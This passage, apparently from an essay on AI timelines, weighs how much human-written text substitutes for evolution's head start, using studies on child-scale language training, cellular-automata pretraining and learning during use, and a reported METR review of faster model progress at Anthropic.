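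Pope's account partly supports both readings. If evolution kept discarding what animals learned, a developer who saves what a system learns can expect to need far less than 1e41 FLOP, as Cannell argued. But language models need less training partly because people recorded what they learned. A developer without human text, such as one trying to rerun evolution, would not have that advantage.

For timelines, the inheritance is an advantage because developers already have the text, though it may not contain enough. If everything that makes people generally intelligent has left traces in what they write, the remaining requirement could be small. If some of it comes from the genome and never appears in text, models could keep improving at mathematics while still lacking it. The mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* fit the second possibility, since people rarely write down how to count mugs, and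 animal vision evolved hundreds of millions of years before writing. But developers have also trained their models on far less visual material than an infant sees, so the weakness may instead reflect a lack of visual data.

### Children and networks with the same number of words

Comparing children with language models gives an estimate of how much the inheritance is worth. By age 13, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 24 trillion words, which is at least 240,000 times as many.

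In the BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Much of the text is speech, subtitles and children's books. Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first round, reported that the winning design scored higher overall than a model trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar, simple comprehension and whether a model generalises from the structure of a sentence or from its surface features. Many teams imitated childhood by starting with easy material, but this mostly didn't help.

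These results count against the idea that a network needs an evolved head start to learn grammar. They provide little evidence about general intelligence, since no model trained on 100 million words can learn algebra or hold a conversation as well as a 13-year-old. The winners also needed a lot of computation for each word. In the second round, the organisers found that scores rose strongly with the computation a team used, even though the number of words was fixed. Nobody in that round beat the organisers' baseline models on the track that combined text with images.

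Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or words. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test covered only 22 words, and a two-year-old knows hundreds, but the camera captured only about 1% of the child's waking life.

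Newer work has tried to get more out of a fixed amount of text by using more computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens, repeated the text many times, penalised large parameters much more heavily than usual, and combined the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimated that with unlimited computation this approach would match an ordinary method with about five times as much data. A fivefold reduction is useful to a developer who is running out of text, but it is small compared with a factor of 240,000.

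The factor of 240,000 is only a rough measure of the newborn's head start. Part of a language model's reading goes toward knowledge that no child has, such as organic chemistry and dozens of languages. The extra reading also doesn't replace the entire head start, because children can still do things that the models can't. If the factor is used as a measure anyway, the head start is worth between five and six orders of magnitude of experience, far less than the 17 orders of magnitude of computation that separate one upbringing from animal evolution.

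### Training on data nobody wrote

If human text is valuable mainly because of what people put into it, data with no human content should teach a network very little. Researchers have tested this with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its current state and the states of its two neighbours. Three cells can be in eight combinations of states, and a rule assigns on or off to each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Some produce a blank row or a repeating pattern, some produce near-random noise, and a few produce intricate structures that move and collide.

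In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained small language models to predict a range of these automata, one model per automaton, then tested them on visual reasoning puzzles and on predicting chess moves. Models trained on complex rules did better than those trained on simple or repetitive ones, and very chaotic rules often gave poor results too. The automata contained nothing about chess or puzzles, so whatever carried over must have been more general, perhaps a tendency to use earlier steps to work out a hidden rule.

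*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary language models. Lee and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with small random neural networks, which produce richer patterns, and trained models on 164 million tokens of their output before any text. The models then predicted text up to 6% better and reached a given level of performance up to 1.6 times faster. Starting with this artificial data also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

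This is evidence against the strongest form of the inheritance argument. Some of what a network gains from human text is a general readiness to learn, and a short program can provide part of that with very little computation. This also gives some support to the hope of finding a simple substitute for our ancestors' environment. But the gains are modest, and the models still had to learn language, facts and nearly every useful skill from people's writing. Showing that the inheritance is dispensable would require training a model on artificial data alone and finding that it could do a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, which nobody has done.

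Reinforcement learning falls between the two cases. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers finds solutions that no person has written down, as with the Riemann hypothesis. It can do this only because it has already learned the necessary concepts and methods from text, so Claude, for example, didn't have to invent prime numbers, complex analysis or Lean.

### Learning during use

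The clearest remaining difference from people is how quickly a model learns after training. Most models' parameters stay fixed during use. A model can still learn from its context, the text it can take into account at once, and can write notes to reread in later sessions. At three tokens per second, a context of a million tokens holds about 90 hours of experience, or a little over two working weeks. A new employee keeps learning for years, usually from a handful of examples of each thing, without having to reread notes each day.

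In a discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one commenter attributes part of the difference to how people study. They follow up what looks promising, stop to think, and reread passages that confused them, while a network in training processes text in the order it is given. Another participant agrees that brains show "it's possible to learn vastly more efficiently than deep nets", and guesses that machines could eventually do far better than brains. Reinforcement learning and long written reasoning have since let models study more like people, but mostly within a task, and the models don't usually retain what they work out.

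This matters for the estimates because Cotra's reason for taking long horizons seriously was that a transformative model would need to learn new skills this efficiently. The achievements of late 2026 provide less evidence about this ability than about any other, since developers can train models on millions of mathematics and programming problems beforehand.

Models may not need it to keep advancing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that share very uncertain. It saw no evidence that algorithms, computation or data would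 seriously hold back progress over the following year, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The measurements again cover work that is easy to check. A model that could become good at an unfamiliar job within a month, from the same few examples a person gets, would be much stronger evidence that AGI needs far less experience than evolution had.
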